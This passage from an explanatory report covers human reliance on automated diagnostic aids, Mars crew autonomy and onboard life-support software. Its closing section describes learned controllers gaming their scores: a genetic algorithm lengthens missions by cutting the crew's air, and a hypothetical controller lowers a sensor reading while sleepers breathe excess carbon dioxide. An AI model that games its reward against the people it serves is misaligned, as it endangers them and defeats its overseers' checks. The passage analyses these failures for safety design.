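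Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) at the Berlin Institute of Technology got a different result from essentially the same task in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. The students worked through five 40-minute blocks with at least six faults in each. All four groups worked without an aid in the first and last blocks, and three of them had one in the blocks between. In the fourth block the aid misdiagnosed one extra fault.

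| What the aid did | Time to identify a fault | Time oxygen was out of range | Misdiagnosed the extra fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no aid) | Longer | Longer | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosed | 28 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed and listed the actions to take | 29 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed, then did everything once the student approved | 21 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

In the last block, without the aids, the students who had used them found faults faster than they had at the start. Those who had carried out the recovery actions themselves also got better at keeping the oxygen in range. The group whose aid had carried out those actions got slightly worse at it, though Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this decline weak.

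These results conflict less than they seem to. Lorenz and colleagues measured how quickly people found a fault, and the Berlin students did no worse on that measure either. The last group failed to develop the skill of holding the oxygen steady by hand, which their aid had been doing for them.

Manzey and colleagues point out another difference between the designs. Lorenz's highest level gave people a fixed interval in which to object, and they couldn't shorten it by approving early. The Berlin students could approve whenever they liked, and those with the most capable aid approved its diagnoses about eight seconds sooner than the others, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. On the most complex faults, these students also tended to skip the small test actions needed to tell two similar causes apart. In life support, a compulsory wait may therefore help when the hazard leaves time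 for it, even if nobody objects during the wait, because people have no reason to rush.

### Looking without seeing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so making people check may not be enough. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who missed it clicked through at their normal pace.

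Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to find out why people followed the aid's wrong diagnoses. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The other student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

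A record of clicks is therefore poor proof that a crew has checked anything. Having a crew member write down the key readings before the aid shows its diagnosis would probably be better. This takes perhaps half a minute, and nobody can write down a reading without taking it in.

None of this makes the aids useless. Let e be the share of faults that an aid misdiagnoses, c the share of those wrong diagnoses that people accept, and m the share of faults that people misdiagnose on their own. If people always accept a correct diagnosis, the aid reduces the total number of wrong repairs when

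e·c < m

In the first Berlin experiment, c was about 43 per cent and m about 9 per cent, so the aid could have been wrong about one fault in five and still done more good than harm. When the aid was right, students diagnosed nearly every fault correctly.

But this counts every mistake as equally serious, and an aid is most likely to be wrong about faults that its designers did not foresee, which are also the ones a crew has never practised. Designers could also overestimate how well the crew will catch the aid's mistakes. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the extra fault correctly, so a designer who treated the crew as an independent check might expect them to miss about one wrong diagnosis in 14, or 7 per cent. The real figure was six times as high. The aid and the person checking it tend to fail together, as the space station's Russian computers did when they shared a faulty part.

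### Practising with an aid that fails

All the Berlin students had heard that the aid was imperfect and that they should check it, but seeing it fail worked better than these warnings alone. In the second experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. When it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 who had already seen it fail followed the diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

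The early failure also affected students' behaviour for longer than it affected their opinions. Their trust in the aid fell sharply, then slowly recovered as it got later faults right, but they kept opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent in the group that had not experienced an early failure. How much crews say they trust a system may therefore be a poor measure of how carefully they watch it.

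The lesson does not carry over from one function to another, however. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained some participants with an aid that failed to raise the alarm for two faults out of ten, and told the others only that it might fail. When the aid later missed a fault, 80 per cent of those who had only been told about failures did not notice before the readings became extreme, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced them. One real miss was enough to teach the group that had only been told, and the two groups did about equally well at the second miss.

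Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the 23 participants followed it, with no difference between the groups. People had learned to distrust the alarm but still believed the diagnosis. Conversely, in an earlier Berlin experiment with 24 people, wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 per cent of its participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. A crew's training should therefore include at least one failure of each of the software's functions.

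The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely across these experiments. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, put the range in earlier studies at 20 to 75 per cent. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 9 of 44 people and 17 of 23. Selection might explain part of it, because the 88 students had first passed a 45-minute test of working without the aid. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the rate for astronauts.

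The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. That is compatible with the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the students with early experience made two errors in 44. A reduction from 20 to 5 per cent is still worth having. On a long voyage, the crew could repeat the lesson by occasionally running a false diagnosis in an onboard simulator. Feeding one into the real system would be riskier, because a crew that expects fakes might ignore a true alarm.

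### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

Several of the same researchers make the broader claim that more automation improves performance while it works but worsens performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base this claim on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which correlated the amount of automation with performance in each experiment. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed, which only nine of the experiments had measured.

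The fall looked much steeper, with a correlation of −0.90, in experiments that compared software that only interprets readings with software that also chooses what to do. If that is right, designers of life support have a clear point at which to stop adding automation. But the figure seems to come from only two experiments, both by the Berlin group, and one of them is the 56-student experiment, in which the effect was described as weak. The analysis ranked groups by whether one did significantly worse than another and ignored the size of the difference, so a small difference can produce a correlation near −1. It also recorded Lorenz's result, in which the group with the medium level of automation did worst, as a mild −0.33. The meta-analysis makes the general trade-off more believable, but it does not establish how large the loss is or where it begins.

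Almost all the evidence came from people, mostly students, doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator of their control room. More automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation, and the expected loss of performance after a failure did not appear.

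Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed, not the software helping the operators, and that good software ought to help with a stuck valve. They also object that the measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what those readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch as automation increased.

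The reply is right about the main point, but the lumberjack effect is still untested among professionals, as Wickens and colleagues accept. Two kinds of failure matter for a habitat. When the scrubber breaks and the software works, more automation is probably better. The experiments with students address the rarer case in which the software itself is wrong or unavailable.

### Eight months without practice

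A person usually takes over from automation after something has gone wrong. Bainbridge (1983) argued that this person needs more skill than average and a lighter workload, but that automation tends to leave people with less practice. The engineers of NASA's chamber tests had the same worry.

Sauer and colleagues tested how fast this skill fades. They gave 25 students and staff from a British university about six hours of training on CAMS. Half learned to follow set procedures, and the others learned how the subsystems affect one another. The researchers tested everyone right after training, then retested the 17 still available after eight months without practice.

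The participants had forgotten surprisingly little. Readings were beyond the limits 3.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.2 per cent. Most of that improvement came on the hardest faults, in which a control panel was dead and no repair was possible. But the second session followed the same plan as the first, so participants had already met those faults and may have remembered them. On the faults they had practised in training, errors rose only from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent.

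After the break, people who had learned procedures took 131 seconds to identify a fault, up from 92. Those who had learned how the system worked took 113 seconds, almost the same as before. A delay of about 40 seconds would matter little if a scrubber failed, but the result supports teaching crews how their air supply works before a long voyage, even if crews who learn procedures do just as well during training.

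The experiment measured how much participants forgot during eight months away, but forgetting is only part of the problem. A crew on the way to Mars would spend that time alongside software that does the job well, and might get used to approving whatever it proposes.

### Faults that are not on the list

AutoCAMS can produce nine faults, and the Berlin students practised with a known set of them. NASA worries more about faults that are not known in advance. *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) reports on a meeting of 59 specialists who discussed what four astronauts would need to solve problems that mission control now solves for them. The specialists concluded that existing diagnostic tools handle only problems similar to past ones, and that people make up for the rest with critical thinking and expertise. Sauer and colleagues' participants got 9 per cent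 of practised faults wrong at the first attempt and 22.5 per cent of new ones, although the new ones were of the same general types.

Several teams have built assistants for this work. *Operator Performance Evaluation of Fault Management Interfaces for Next-Generation Spacecraft* (2008) describes an experiment with two cockpit designs that have different levels of automation. In both, screens replace most switches and paper checklists, which makes automated diagnosis easier to add. But the diagnosis, the evidence for it and the controls are then all on the same screens, so a handheld gas meter becomes more valuable as an independent check.

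Daphne-AT, a newer assistant from Texas A&M University, compares sensor readings with known anomalies, suggests likely causes and brings up the matching procedure. Its developers have tried it in the laboratory and in HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston where crews of four live for several weeks at a time, in conditions much closer to a mission than a short laboratory session. But comparing diagnosis times, accuracy, workload and trust with and without the assistant tests only its benefits, unless the researchers also make it give a confident wrong answer and then withdraw the assistant. The most useful test would be a fault missing from its list of known anomalies, because the nearest match could look convincing.

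### What crews say they want

Anderson (2026) asked potential users about AI in spacecraft for a doctoral thesis at Colorado State University, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*. Most of the 25 people who answered had been astronauts or had lived in simulated missions on Earth. None favoured fully autonomous decision-making. They consistently preferred AI as an "assistant" under human supervision, and they considered an always-available override essential. They would accept very little risk from AI in navigation or life support, but more in scientific experiments.

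The group Anderson approached had 123 members, and 25 of them, about a fifth, replied. Even if those 25 had been a random sample, as many as a dozen of the 123 could favour full autonomy without any of them being among those who replied. People with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to answer. Still, the agreement among the 25 is striking, and it fits NASA's override rule.

The arrangement that Anderson's respondents prefer is not necessarily the safest one. In the Berlin experiments, every aid was an assistant supervised by a student, who could reject its diagnosis and check the evidence with a click. Even so, between a third and a half of the first group to encounter a wrong diagnosis accepted it. An override would not have helped these students, because they saw no reason to use it. A crew could have everything the respondents asked for and still approve the wrong repair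 to their oxygen supply.

Some measures that would protect crews are irritating, and few people would ask for them. These include compulsory waits, written readings, and drills in which the software deliberately misleads its users. Designers who simply gave crews the interface they liked best would probably drop these measures first.

Preferences still matter for safety because people work around systems they dislike, as the staff of NASA's water plant did. Anderson's respondents all wanted to help develop and train the AI they would use. This has a clear safety benefit, because a crew that had helped build its own system would be better prepared to tell the system's faults from hardware faults, which even the water plant's programmers found hard at first.

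### How far students can stand in for crews

The students resemble astronauts more than volunteers in most psychology experiments do. Most had technical training, and Sauer and colleagues chose students who met the basic criteria for trainee astronauts. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, collects data from both novices and licensed operators because it considers each source to have its own strengths and weaknesses. Novices are easier to find in large numbers, and researchers can train them all the same way.

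Time is the bigger difference. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to produce in a few hours effects that normally take months or years to develop. Their students saw the aid diagnose as many as 20 faults in two hours. If a habitat's software diagnosed one fault a week, its crew would need 20 weeks to see as many. The students had far more practice per hour than a crew would, so the experiments probably understate the loss of manual skill, as Manzey and colleagues suspect.

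Crews might follow wrong advice more or less often than the students did. Months of correct diagnoses could make crews careless, although in the Berlin experiment the students made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Crews would also have a colleague to ask and hours to examine a typical air fault, where the students had minutes. They would have a stronger reason to check the advice too, because they would be breathing the air, whereas the students were taking part for €70.

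## Plans for onboard software to replace mission control on Mars missions

When something fails on the International Space Station, most of the people who work out why are in Houston. In *From Space to Street*, Vera (2025) counts about 70 flight controllers across three daily shifts, covering 22 specialities and supported by more than 30 engineers. A Mars crew would probably have four people, and they would have to start work on an urgent fault before anyone on Earth had heard of it. NASA hopes that onboard software can make up for some of the missing experts.

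### What the controllers do

Controllers watch the station's data, send most of its commands and talk the crew through repairs. When a fault occurs, they find what failed, work out what else the failure affects and look for a workaround, according to McTigue, Panontin and colleagues in *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*. Each controller specialises in one system and trains for about two years before certification.

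The knock-on effects of a failure are easy to misjudge. McTigue and colleagues recount a training exercise that began with the American laboratory's two cooling-water loops joined into one. A relay computer then failed, which cut off the data on part of the cooling water. The trainees didn't see why this mattered and put off restarting the computer. Their instructors then simulated an ammonia leak. The trainees could not see the leak without the missing data, and they could not tell which of the two ammonia loops it came from because the water loops were joined. They had to vent both ammonia loops, which would have damaged the station beyond repair, and the crew would probably have died anyway.

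As soon as the relay computer stopped, an experienced controller would have considered the next worst failure and separated the loops. Four astronauts can't each learn 22 specialities to that depth, so identifying the next worst failure is one of the first jobs NASA wants software to help with.

### What the delay removes

Mars is between roughly 55 and 400 million km from Earth, so a message sent at the speed of light and its reply take from 6 to 44 minutes in total. When the Sun lies between the planets, there is little or no contact for two to three weeks (Badger, 2018, *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*).

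Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* that even a round-trip delay of five to ten seconds can stop controllers from catching a crew member's mistake in time. At one to five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions themselves, and at around ten minutes, controllers can no longer run the ship from Earth moment to moment. These are estimates because no crew has flown with a delay much longer than Apollo's three seconds.

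During the Apollo 13 emergency, controllers believed one fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. The crew had to start up the lunar lander and save their navigation data in that time, but the data transfer alone normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they went, while the crew read back steps and asked questions. When Mars is farthest from Earth, a question and its answer take about 44 minutes to travel, so even an answer to a question asked at the start would have arrived about 26 minutes after the power ran out.

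Slow faults are different. If a diagnosis takes k exchanges of messages, the crew can leave it to Earth when

k · 2D/c + Earth's working time + the crew's time to act < time to effect.

Suppose the scrubber fails in the example cabin when carbon dioxide is already at 2 mmHg. The crew have about 85 minutes before they reach NASA's limit, enough for one exchange of messages with Earth at the longest delay but not quite two. They have about 18 hours, or about 25 exchanges, before they reach the level that the Apollo 13 crew endured. Mission control could still do a lot to save them, but it could not help in time if there were a hole in the cabin wall.

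### How often a crew would need help

Vera lists 68 high-priority fault investigations on the station, of which 33, an average of 1.7 a year, needed urgent diagnosis. Panontin, Parisi and colleagues (2021) had earlier counted 35 urgent cases out of 67 for 2002 to 2019, so deciding what counts as urgent takes some judgement. The station also has about 29 alarms a year that require immediate action by the crew or the ground.

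If urgent faults arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − exp(−λt).

At the station's rate, the chance of at least one such fault in a 30-day mission is 13 per cent. *Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles* (Wu, Parisi and colleagues, 2024), by NASA researchers, uses a similar figure of more than 10 per cent. Over a Mars mission of about three years, a crew should expect about five such faults, with about a 0.6 per cent chance of none. A Mars ship would have less equipment to fail than the station, but it would also be new, and the station's rate was about twice as high in its early years.

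### One fault, replayed on the way to Mars

On 11 December 2013, one of the International Space Station's two external ammonia loops became too cold, and software shut down its pump. The other loop could not carry the whole load, so about half of the station's equipment was at risk of overheating. But if the pump were restarted, ammonia that was too cold could freeze and break the heat exchangers, which would let ammonia into the cabin. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the incident in *Extreme Problem Solving II*.

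More than 30 alarms sounded in the first half hour. Some controllers began restarting the pump within minutes, while others decided which equipment to switch off or move to the second loop. They told the crew to carry on as normal. About half an hour in, they saw that the loop was still too cold. They had commanded a valve to send the ammonia round the cooling circuit, but the valve had jammed. Engineers searched manufacturing records that existed only on the ground. After days of failed workarounds, astronauts replaced the pump module on a spacewalk.

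With a 20-minute delay each way, mission control's first reply would reach the ship at least 40 minutes after the first alarm. The crew would need to discover before then that the restart had not worked. In Parisi and colleagues' version, one astronaut restarts the pump, a second checks each step, and the other two decide what to switch off, so nobody is free to investigate the valve or sleep. Mission control would not try to move the valve remotely, because any command would arrive 40 minutes after the readings that prompted it.

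Software could help a great deal here without being allowed to control the pump. It could trace 30 alarms back to one loop, list what would overheat first, and compare the valve's commanded position with the temperature downstream. That comparison matters most, because a crew who believed the valve had moved might leave dangerously cold ammonia circulating.

The American oxygen generator failed more slowly in July 2010. According to Wu and colleagues, engineers feared that damaged membranes might let hydrogen into the oxygen and start a fire, and they took two days to decide to replace the part. The generator then shut down again while the crew and controllers were preparing for the repair. Controllers tried several times to restart it before its data log showed that odd sensor readings had tripped a software check. Meanwhile, the station relied on the Russian oxygen generator.

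A Mars crew could get the same help if they had enough oxygen in tanks. Four people use about 22 kg in a week, which would be long enough for Earth to do most of the diagnosis. They would use about 67 kg during a three-week communications blackout. Stored oxygen may be a better investment than a more capable diagnostic program, because it also gives the crew time to deal with faults that nobody has foreseen.

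### A ship that waits in orbit

Badger led a NASA study of a ship that stays in Mars orbit while its crew work on the surface. The mission spends about 500 days at Mars, and the ship must be fit to take the crew home afterwards. It has to operate without help from Earth when the Sun blocks communication. It also loses contact for an hour of every two-hour orbit as it passes behind Mars, so any fault should leave at least several hours before it becomes critical.

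The study compared the station's life support with what such a ship would need. "Time to critical" here means the time from the first sign of trouble to serious harm to operations if nobody responds.

| Function | Time between human commands, station | Needed | Time to critical, station | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, humidity and air quality | Minutes | Days to months | Minutes to months | Hours to months |
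| Pressure and oxygen | Minutes | Weeks to months | Minutes to hours | Hours |
| Water | Hours | Weeks to months | Minutes (a leak) to weeks | Hours (a leak) to months |

The gap is very large, but software doesn't have to close all of it. Badger recommends simpler equipment, fewer connections between systems and, where designers can avoid them, no toxic coolants, which removes the need for equipment to detect them. An empty ship is also easier to look after because its water recovery and oxygen supply can be shut off and its pressure lowered. Shutting off the oxygen supply also reduces the fire risk.

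### The habitat demonstration in Houston

*Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System for Autonomous Spacecraft Habitat* (Aaseng, Frank and colleagues) describes a multi-day test of this kind of software at Johnson Space Center. The test used real flight computers and power distribution but simulated the life support, partly with recordings from earlier equipment tests.

The software scheduled power for 13 pieces of equipment, two hours ahead in five-minute steps. It also detected and diagnosed faults, worked out which functions and backups each fault had removed, and made a new schedule. The trainees in the ammonia exercise had no such list of lost backups.

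The software diagnosed problems using a model that links each possible fault to the tests it would cause to fail. For example, a seized scrubber fan would fail both an airflow test and a carbon dioxide test, while a worn scrubber bed would fail only the second. If the carbon dioxide test fails but the airflow test passes, the software rules out a fan fault and suspects the bed. This diagnosis can be wrong if the airflow sensor is stuck on an old, healthy reading. Readings from a working sensor vary slightly, so the software marked any reading that had stopped changing as unreliable and ignored the test that depended on it.

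Two of the eight scenarios had no faults. In the others, engineers disabled one flight computer, cut power to two, corrupted messages, cut off a battery, reconnected it, and introduced a fault in a machine that recovers hydrogen from methane. The software handled all of them. When the methane machine failed, for example, it also shut down the Sabatier reactor, whose methane now had nowhere to go. But the team had 152 types of fault for the power system and only five for life support, so this was mainly a test of power management.

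The battery fault came five minutes into a 55-minute eclipse, when the habitat had no solar power. The software switched off the three lowest-priority items: the oxygen generator's fan, the cabin air fan and the atmosphere monitor. That wasn't enough, so it also switched off an experiment rack for 30 minutes, the longest its specimen freezer could go without power. This brought consumption to 1.098 kilowatt-hours, just under the 1.134 that the rules allowed it to draw from the remaining battery.

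Those priorities, which ranked the freezer above both the ventilation and the monitor, suited an empty habitat. If people had been asleep inside, the carbon dioxide they exhaled could have pooled around their faces for most of an hour while the monitor was off.

The shortage came from a rule against using more than 30 per cent of a battery's charge. Limits like this mainly help batteries last longer. One full battery held 3.78 kilowatt-hours, and running everything for the whole eclipse would have taken about 2.2 kilowatt-hours, or 58 per cent. The team had invented the simulated equipment's energy figures to create interesting problems. Most crews would accept some battery wear to keep air moving, but the software treated the limit as fixed and had no instruction about when to break it.

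NASA intended this technology for Gateway, a planned station near the Moon that crews would visit for about 30 days at a time. Between visits, the software would have run real equipment for long periods with no one aboard. In 2025, the White House proposed cancelling the project, and no part of the station has launched.

### Telling the software that people are aboard

How much the software may do without permission should depend on whether the ship is occupied, even if the diagnostic software is the same. In an appendix to Badger's study, Stan Love and Jeremy Frank explain that a robotic spacecraft in trouble can switch off nearly everything and wait for instructions. When people are aboard, life support and lighting must stay on, which uses power and produces heat, so the ship has less margin while more faults are dangerous. Love and Frank propose that the software offer the crew several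 courses of action, recommend one, and get permission before some critical actions.

Software can reasonably have full authority to stop the fans, lower the pressure or turn off the oxygen in an empty ship. When a crew is aboard, it could still cut power to the freezer without asking, but the crew should approve anything that reduces their air unless a fire or leak leaves no time to ask.

Switching between the two settings is also dangerous. If the software wrongly registers the ship as empty, it may turn off the crew's air. The opposite error wastes power and keeps more oxygen in the cabin than necessary. The occupied setting should therefore be the default, and a departing crew should have to cancel it deliberately, perhaps with a switch outside the last hatch.

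Software that inferred occupancy from movement or use of the controls would make its worst mistake when the crew was unconscious, because it could conclude that the cabin was empty. Carbon dioxide is better evidence because, with the scrubber paused, four people raise its level in the example cabin by about 0.7 mmHg an hour, whether or not they are awake.

### Help for a crew on their own

NASA calls the wider programme Earth-independent operations. In Vera's outline, onboard systems automate as much as they safely can, the crew act as extra sensors and as problem-solvers, and Earth handles everything that isn't urgent. The crew also need a way to inhibit the automation.

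With NASA funding, researchers at Purdue University and two other universities built a simulated Moon habitat to study such arrangements. Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues report in *HabSim-HMS* that it can manage 30 types of failure automatically. They first wrote a rule for each situation, but the number of rules grew rapidly as they added faults, so they also used the same kind of fault-and-test model as the Houston demonstration.

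In one worked example, a meteorite disables the nuclear generator, which supplies up to three-quarters of the habitat's power. An operator on Earth learns of this late, but a simplified model of the habitat predicts that the battery will reach a critical level in eight minutes. The operator turns off the heating to save the battery. The model then predicts that the habitat will get too cold before another command can arrive, so the operator turns the heating back on and tests different schedules in the model before using one.

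Forecasting in this way lets people on Earth send commands suited to the conditions that will exist when the commands arrive. It works only as well as the model. Eight minutes' warning is also more useful on the Moon than at Mars, where a signal's round trip alone can take 44 minutes.

NASA has since asked companies what AI they could offer to suggest causes for unforeseen faults, predict how long those faults will take to have an effect, and write and check new repair procedures. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* reports that replies were due by 18 February 2026 and that the request was for planning and did not offer a contract. NASA's test equipment includes carbon dioxide scrubbers and urine processors.

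Software that writes new procedures would do much more than the software in Houston, which chose among actions that its programmers had provided. New procedures are also what a crew would most need after a fault that no one had anticipated. But a new procedure has no record of success, and exchanging messages with the controllers who would normally review it can take up to 44 minutes round trip.

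### ARIA and the person who must confirm

*ARIA*, a 2026 proposal, would give this work to language models. It is meant for habitats that recycle air with algae, plants and bacteria, which can react to a disturbance in ways that conventional fault detection was not built to follow. The five-layer design starts with ordinary fault detection and adds a network of specialised reasoning agents that examine individual subsystems and how problems might spread between them. A language model with access to reference documents then combines their findings and gives the crew a ranked list of options in plain language. No output can operate equipment until a person confirms it.

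The proposal works through a hypothetical emergency on paper. The carbon dioxide scrubber loses performance just as the algae tank's acidity goes out of control, and the crew cannot reach Earth. With *ARIA*'s help, they find a single intervention that deals with both problems. Carbon dioxide peaks at 6.4 mmHg, below the proposal's 7.6 mmHg threshold for impaired thinking, and the algae survive. Without help, the algae die before contact with Earth resumes.

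The scenario shows how the parts would fit together, but it is weak evidence that they would work. Its designers decided what the unaided crew would miss and compared *ARIA* with a tired crew who had no help. It would be fairer to compare *ARIA* with a real crew using the conventional diagnostic software. A harder test would have *ARIA* confidently recommend the wrong action. The carbon dioxide peak of 6.4 mmHg is more than twice NASA's limit, so the people confirming the plan might well have headaches.

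### What a confirmation is worth

Let e be the chance that the recommended action is wrong, r the chance that the crew reject it if it is wrong, and w the chance that they reject it if it is right. H is the harm from carrying out a wrong action, G the harm from blocking a right one, and d the cost of the time that confirmation takes. Asking the crew is worthwhile when

e·r·H > (1 − e)·w·G + d

In the first Berlin experiment, students who could look up every relevant reading rejected about 57 per cent of wrong diagnoses. A crew with no way to check a diagnosis might approve everything. Then r and w would both be zero, and confirmation would take time without preventing any mistakes.

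In *ARIA*'s algae emergency, the crew could check only some of the relevant facts. They could measure the carbon dioxide with a handheld meter and the tank's acidity with a test strip, which would confirm that both problems exist. But the choice depends on how the algae will respond to the proposed remedy, and these measurements wouldn't show that.

The crew can check the software's diagnosis without understanding its reasoning if the software starts with a step they can undo and predicts the result beforehand. In the example cabin, turning on a backup scrubber that removes carbon dioxide twice as fast as four people exhale it should lower the level by about 0.7 mmHg in an hour. If the handheld meter shows no change, the diagnosis or the repair is wrong. The crew can't use this method for irreversible steps, such as emptying the algae tank, so those should wait for a reply from Earth if there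 is time.

Asking several language models and following the majority is a poorer substitute. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) tested three openly available models on ten mission emergencies, six times each, and measured how consistently they chose the same action. Consistency is useful because a crew could hardly rely on advice that changed every time they asked. But models trained on similar text can all make the same mistake, much as backup computers running the same program can all crash together.

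Requiring confirmation from the crew fails when nobody can give it. A sleeping crew is the easier case, because most scrubber faults leave hours for an alarm to wake someone. An unconscious crew cannot confirm anything, so under a strict version of *ARIA*'s rule the software would display the best option without carrying it out, even if the crew were dying.

NASA requires that life-critical functions run without Earth and that the ship protect an incapacitated crew. To meet this requirement, engineers could give the simple controllers a short list of protective actions, such as starting the backup scrubber or releasing stored oxygen, and test each one before launch. The controllers could then take these actions without human confirmation. A person would still have to approve any action the language model devised, and that person could be on Earth if the fault developed slowly enough. The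 timer that triggers the protective actions should also run on the simple controllers, so that the language model can't gain authority by reporting that the crew are unfit.

### Assistants that only advise

The language models that space agencies have tried so far are much more modest. Wukong, which has been on China's Tiangong station since July 2025, answers the crew's questions about procedures and faults. NASA and Google have tested a medical assistant for crews who can't call a doctor on Earth. In three trial cases, doctors rated its diagnoses as 74 per cent likely to be correct for flank pain, 80 per cent for ear pain and 88 per cent for an ankle injury. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a group of AI agents for spacewalks without help from Earth, which combine data about the astronaut's body and the task.

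None of these systems needs control of the air supply to be useful. Some of the medical assistant's advice is also fairly easy to check. If an ankle is swollen, for example, a crew member can press on it and ask where it hurts. Advice about flank pain is harder to check because a kidney stone and a strained muscle can feel alike, and the doctors had the least confidence in the assistant in these cases. Advice about air is similarly hard to check unless the crew have a separate meter.

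Limited computing power is another reason to keep such assistants separate from life support. McTigue and colleagues note that computers built to withstand radiation can be years or even decades behind those on Earth. A large language model might therefore have to run on faster but less robust hardware, which radiation could crash at any time. That risk is acceptable for an adviser, provided the pumps, valves and alarms keep working when the adviser stops.

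## Tests of whether language models protect people who depend on them

An assistant that only gives advice can't hurt anyone until a person acts on its mistake. Software that controls the air directly needs a stronger guarantee of safety, because its goal may conflict with the crew's survival. Such conflicts arose in programs trained to run simulated habitats more than 20 years before anyone tested language models for them.

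### A longer mission on less air

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Control Life Support Systems*, Klein, Subramanian and colleagues (2004) rewarded a learning program for making a mission last in BioSim, a simulated habitat with crew, crops, air, water, waste and power. The program beat an expert's controller by exploiting nonlinearities, where the simulation's response is out of proportion to the change in a setting.

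A program might score well in a simulation by running a scrubber at half load, where it appears far more efficient. This strategy is useful if the real scrubber behaves the same way, but it could fail in a real cabin if the efficiency is a mistake in the simulation. The score is the same either way, so someone has to work out why the strategy succeeds.

The simpler simulation that Kortenkamp and colleagues used in 2001 is small enough to check by hand. Its four crew members start with four units of clean air an hour. At most activity levels they lose 5 per cent of whatever they receive, and the recycling machine returns the rest. Without top-ups, the hourly supply after t hours is

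A(t) = 4 × 0.95^t

The supply of recycled air falls to a quarter of normal after about 27 hours, and the mission ends if it stays below that level for more than three hours. The controller can instead use stored air, of which there are 100 units. A simple policy of using the stores first lasted 56 hours, which matches 25 hours of stored air followed by about 31 hours of declining recycled air.

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines its best strategies, found one that lasted 702 hours. This strategy let the air run very low, gave the crew a burst from the store, and repeated this until the store was empty. The store holds 25 full hours of air, so using one about every 27 hours accounts for nearly the whole mission.

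Part of this gain came from skill, because spreading a reserve over the mission works much better than using it up early. If the simulation had allowed small top-ups, replacing the lost 5 per cent every hour would have kept everyone on full air for about 500 hours. The rest of the gain came from giving the crew about half their normal air on average, which worked because the simulated crew lost less air when they received less. Real people use roughly the same amount of oxygen however the controller delivers it, so this saving would not occur with a real crew.

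The score was also flawed because it counted only hours. The crew's scientific work depended on their activity and on how much air, water and food they got. It averaged 1.8 units an hour, compared with 5.8 under the simple policy.

Learned controllers don't always behave like this. Jones mentions one by Quasny and Pyeatt that managed simulated water well enough that missions no longer ended because it ran out. The 2001 team also tried a reinforcement learner that took one action in ten at random and lost 10,000 points each time the crew's supplies failed. Nobody could train it that way with people inside, because it learns by making errors. *The Roles of Machine Learning in Robust Autonomous Systems* (Kortenkamp, 2001) lists as an open problem how to guarantee safety when a controller trained in simulation moves to the real system.

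### A good reading and bad air

A perfect simulation would not repair a bad score. Suppose two of the four people in the example cabin sleep in a compartment of 10 cubic metres, and the only carbon dioxide sensor is in the main cabin. A fan pushes cabin air through the compartment at Q cubic metres a second. The designers reward a learning controller for a low reading and for saving electricity:

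score = −(sensor reading) − k × (fan power)

The constant k sets how much the electricity counts. Carbon dioxide in the compartment settles at

compartment level = sensor reading + N·r·R·T / Q

Here N is 2 and r is the carbon dioxide each person exhales, about 23 moles a day on average (somewhat less when asleep). At 10 litres of air a second, carbon dioxide in the sleepers' air is about 1 mmHg higher than the reading. The controller can raise its score by slowing the fan to 2 litres a second, which widens the gap to nearly 5 mmHg. With a reading of 1 mmHg, carbon dioxide in the sleepers' air would rise to about 6 mmHg, twice NASA's limit, and would get most of the way there within three hours. The reading would fall for a while, because less of the sleepers' carbon dioxide would reach the sensor.

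A second sensor in the compartment would help, but a controller that keeps learning may find a setting that freshens the air around any fixed sensor but not elsewhere. A handheld meter is a better check if its readings never enter the score, because the controller then cannot learn to optimize for them.

### The trapped executive

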